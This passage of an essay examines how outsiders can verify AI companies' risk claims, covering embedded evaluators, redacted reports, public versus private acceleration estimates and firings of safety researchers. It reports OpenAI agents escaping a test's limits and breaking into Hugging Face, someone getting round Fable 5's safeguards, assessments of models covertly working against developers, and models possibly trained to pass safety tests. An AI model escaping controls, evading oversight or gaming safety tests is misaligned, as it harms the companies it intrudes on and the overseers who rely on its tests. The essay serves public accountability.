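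Company leaders have since become much more open about wanting a slower pace, as Amodei and Altman were in September 2026. The accusation now fits some of their employees better. Mills's sources anonymously described models that may be impossible to control. They may have had good reasons for withholding their names, such as keeping their jobs or honouring confidentiality agreements, but the public can't tell who they are or what they have seen.

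A company can overstate one danger and understate another. An executive might exaggerate what AI will be able to do next year, which attracts investors, and say little about the current model's bad behavior in a test, which might delay the model's release if disclosed. Checking this would require comparing the company's private forecasts and test results with its public statements.

Little of that material is public. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI, so it reveals far less about Anthropic's leaders, the main targets of Sacks's accusation. The exhibits mostly show what Hassabis's rivals suspected of him, although his complaint of January 2016 shows that he too was privately warning about danger. No private messages from most academics and campaigners have been published.

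## How far outsiders can check AI risk claims

Outsiders have seen few private messages about AI risk, so they mostly have to ask whether a company has described its evidence fairly. In Iraq, UN inspectors and later the Iraq Survey Group could compare the weapons claims with what they found. The nearest equivalents for AI are evaluators, small organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In autumn 2026 some evaluators began working inside the companies, though with much less authority than the inspectors had.

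### Evaluators who work by invitation

Iraq let the inspectors back in because the Security Council demanded it and the United States was threatening war. AI companies admit evaluators voluntarily and set the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company said it could not publish all the evidence itself because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

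METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It is still not disinterested. Anthropic can revoke METR's access, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR also says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

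These ties might make METR reluctant to embarrass Anthropic. They might also mean that people at both organizations share assumptions about how dangerous AI is, much as allied intelligence services shared assumptions about Saddam. METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against reluctance, but the two organizations could still share those assumptions.

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company named four "embedded assessors" in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their assignments:

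| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
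| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, and no published results about models used only inside the company |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

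Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits essential. By contrast, readers of the CIA's 2002 white paper weren't told that caveats were missing.

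Other terms are more worrying. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, but the public may learn of a danger only after it has passed. The ban on publishing results about internal models covers the kind of model that frightened the employees who spoke anonymously to Axios. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so OpenAI's overseers will know more than the public.

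### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on their first assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. The staff studied internal records and test scores, but did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models themselves.

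METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

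METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

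Anthropic's own figures would have justified "probably not yet", so "not yet" slightly overstated the certainty and made the situation look less alarming than the private report did. The public evidence doesn't show why the wording differed. Someone may have been simplifying a long document, or may have preferred not to admit how close the company was to a threshold in its own safety policy.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so it did not concede METR's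 point about July. Still, it changed its public position within five days of the review, whereas WINPAC had published no reassessment of Iraq's biological weapons almost two years after the invasion.

METR had found a similar fault in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It considered the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also miscounted a staff survey, treating one missing answer as a "no". The mistake again made the danger look smaller, which fits poorly with David Sacks's theory that the company exaggerates the danger to win regulation.

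Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Redactions had been a smaller problem in an earlier exercise covering four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said those redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

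Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sincere, since a company that fears a race would not want to speed up its rivals. But it would give the same reason if it only wanted to protect its profits. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

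### The claim about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in hacking ability. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Techdirt wrote that this could be "the greatest marketing hype ever" or appropriate caution, but was probably something in between. People in the industry had told its writer that the model was useful but not magical.

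The claim covers two skills. A hacker first has to find a flaw, such as a program mishandling an unusually long password, and then exploit it by building an attack that takes control of the computer. Many flaws never lead to a working attack, so a model could be very good at one skill and ordinary at the other.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The evidence was stronger for the skill that most justified keeping the model away from criminals than for the one that would most help defenders search their own software. Defenders can also use working attacks, however, to decide which flaws to fix first.

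If the trend was right, models would have reached this ability by about November anyway, so what Anthropic described came early but wasn't far from what people expected. In September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is only modest support for Anthropic's claim, because OpenAI, though a rival with no reason to flatter Anthropic, shares its interest in making AI sound powerful.

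Damage to an outside organization is harder to dismiss as advertising. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes the incident and asks the British government how it has responded. The incident shows that AI agents could break into a real company's systems, though it doesn't show what Mythos Preview could do in April.

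It is harder to judge whether Anthropic believed its own claim. Restricting the model meant giving up sales, but it was also good publicity. In June Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Techdirt reported that days later the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and a companion model after someone found a way around the safeguards. The tip had come from Amazon, which had a financial reason to keep quiet as one of Anthropic's largest investors. This suggests that Amazon took the danger seriously. The administration may simply have believed Anthropic's description of the models.

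### Forecasts that can be scored

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

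People close to the subject also underestimated the acceleration. METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's surprise is some evidence that it did not go to Anthropic looking for a dramatic result.

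These scores make it harder to accuse people who warned of rapid progress of exaggerating it, but they don't confirm the warnings of catastrophe. A model that solves 94 percent of the math problems may still do as it is told. A catastrophe would also require safeguards to fail, and either models to act against people's wishes or people to misuse them.

Some warnings have relied on evidence that did not exist. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference that an AI-controlled drone in a simulation had killed its operator for interfering with its mission. After newspapers repeated the story, he said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He seems to have sincerely believed in the danger, but its plausibility does not make his original account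 true.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That finding did not make the original warning false, because the warning was about what might happen. But by watching for misuse and reporting the result, OpenAI did more than the intelligence agencies did when inspectors found no weapons in Iraq in early 2003.

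### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

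Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the public ought to know, and a company can enforce a rule more eagerly against people who embarrass it. To judge the two accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent METR, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees who weren't working on safety.

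The dismissals make evaluators' work harder, even if the company had good grounds for them. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR may decide to say less. Colleagues of the CIA analysts who left WINPAC after questioning the Iraq estimates may have done the same.

### Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation

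Kaufmann's four signs can also apply to people who play down a danger, if the second and third are reversed. Someone who plays down a danger takes the most comforting view of one question after another and accepts weaker evidence for reassuring claims than for alarming ones. The table applies the signs to Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview and to President Trump's claim in September 2026 that the idea of AI destroying humanity is "a HOAX".

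| Sign | Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Trump on the "hoax" |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested experts would find it implausible | Not for exploiting flaws, and unclear for finding them | Yes, since many researchers had privately reported some concern |
| Extreme answers to unrelated questions | No, since Anthropic took a reassuring view of its research speed in August | Partly, since he dismissed both the danger and the speakers' honesty |
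| A double standard for evidence | Unknown without Anthropic's internal tests | Yes, since he offered no evidence that anyone was pretending |
| Circular reasoning | Only if someone cites the restricted release as proof of the danger | Unclear, since he gave little reasoning |

Trump's claim does badly largely because "hoax" is a strong word. A critic who said a catastrophe was much less likely than Amodei suggests would easily do well on the first sign, because experts disagree widely about the odds. Trump's administration had restricted Anthropic's models in June, so it did not dismiss every danger from AI.

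Anthropic's claim does better on these signs, but partly because it was a modest one about what an existing model could do, and outsiders could test much of it. They are harder to apply to a warning that AI may one day escape human control, because no disinterested group of experts has been able to observe whether that happens.

### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

Bush's statement that Iraq possessed chemical weapons was either true or false on the day he made it. Many AI risk claims are about the future, and later events may provide little evidence of whether they were right. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the first person had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so the result favours the second estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

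Warnings about AI can also change the outcome they predict, whereas Bush's claims could not change whether Iraq already had weapons. If companies slow down because of Amodei's essay and no disaster follows, his supporters will say the warning worked and his critics will say it was never needed.

Searchers in Iraq also knew roughly what a stockpile would look like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a safety test because it was trained in ways that taught it to pass such tests, so an inspector who finds no problem in a model learns less than one who finds a bunker empty. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, also criticizes companies for rarely making standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly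 verify or falsify.

In other ways AI risk claims are easier to check. The American and British governments were each promoting one policy, whereas people who talk about AI risk have opposing incentives. Someone well informed is therefore more likely to challenge a false claim, though listeners can always find an expert who agrees with them.

Much of the evidence is public too. Anyone can test a released model, and METR has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. In 2002, no member of the public could have tested Iraq's aluminium tubes. But AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders are least able to test the models that matter most.

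### Who could compel the documents

No official inquiry with the power to compel documents seems to have examined whether AI risk claims were made in good faith. Musk's lawsuit did not settle that question. The antitrust case over the proposed slowdown concerns a different question, though it could make more private messages public.

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. The company's head in Britain and Ireland refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted material was too commercially sensitive to share, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

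Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that a reason for withholding material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is good, since the US Congress received a classified estimate on Iraq that the public could not read. Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers but have little means of enforcing an order, least of all against an American company.

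The US Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The unredacted report would help Congress judge how fast AI is improving, but it might show little about anyone's honesty. An inquiry into good faith would also need the drafts of Anthropic's August risk report and its writers' messages to each other. These might explain why the public version left out the doubt expressed in the private one.
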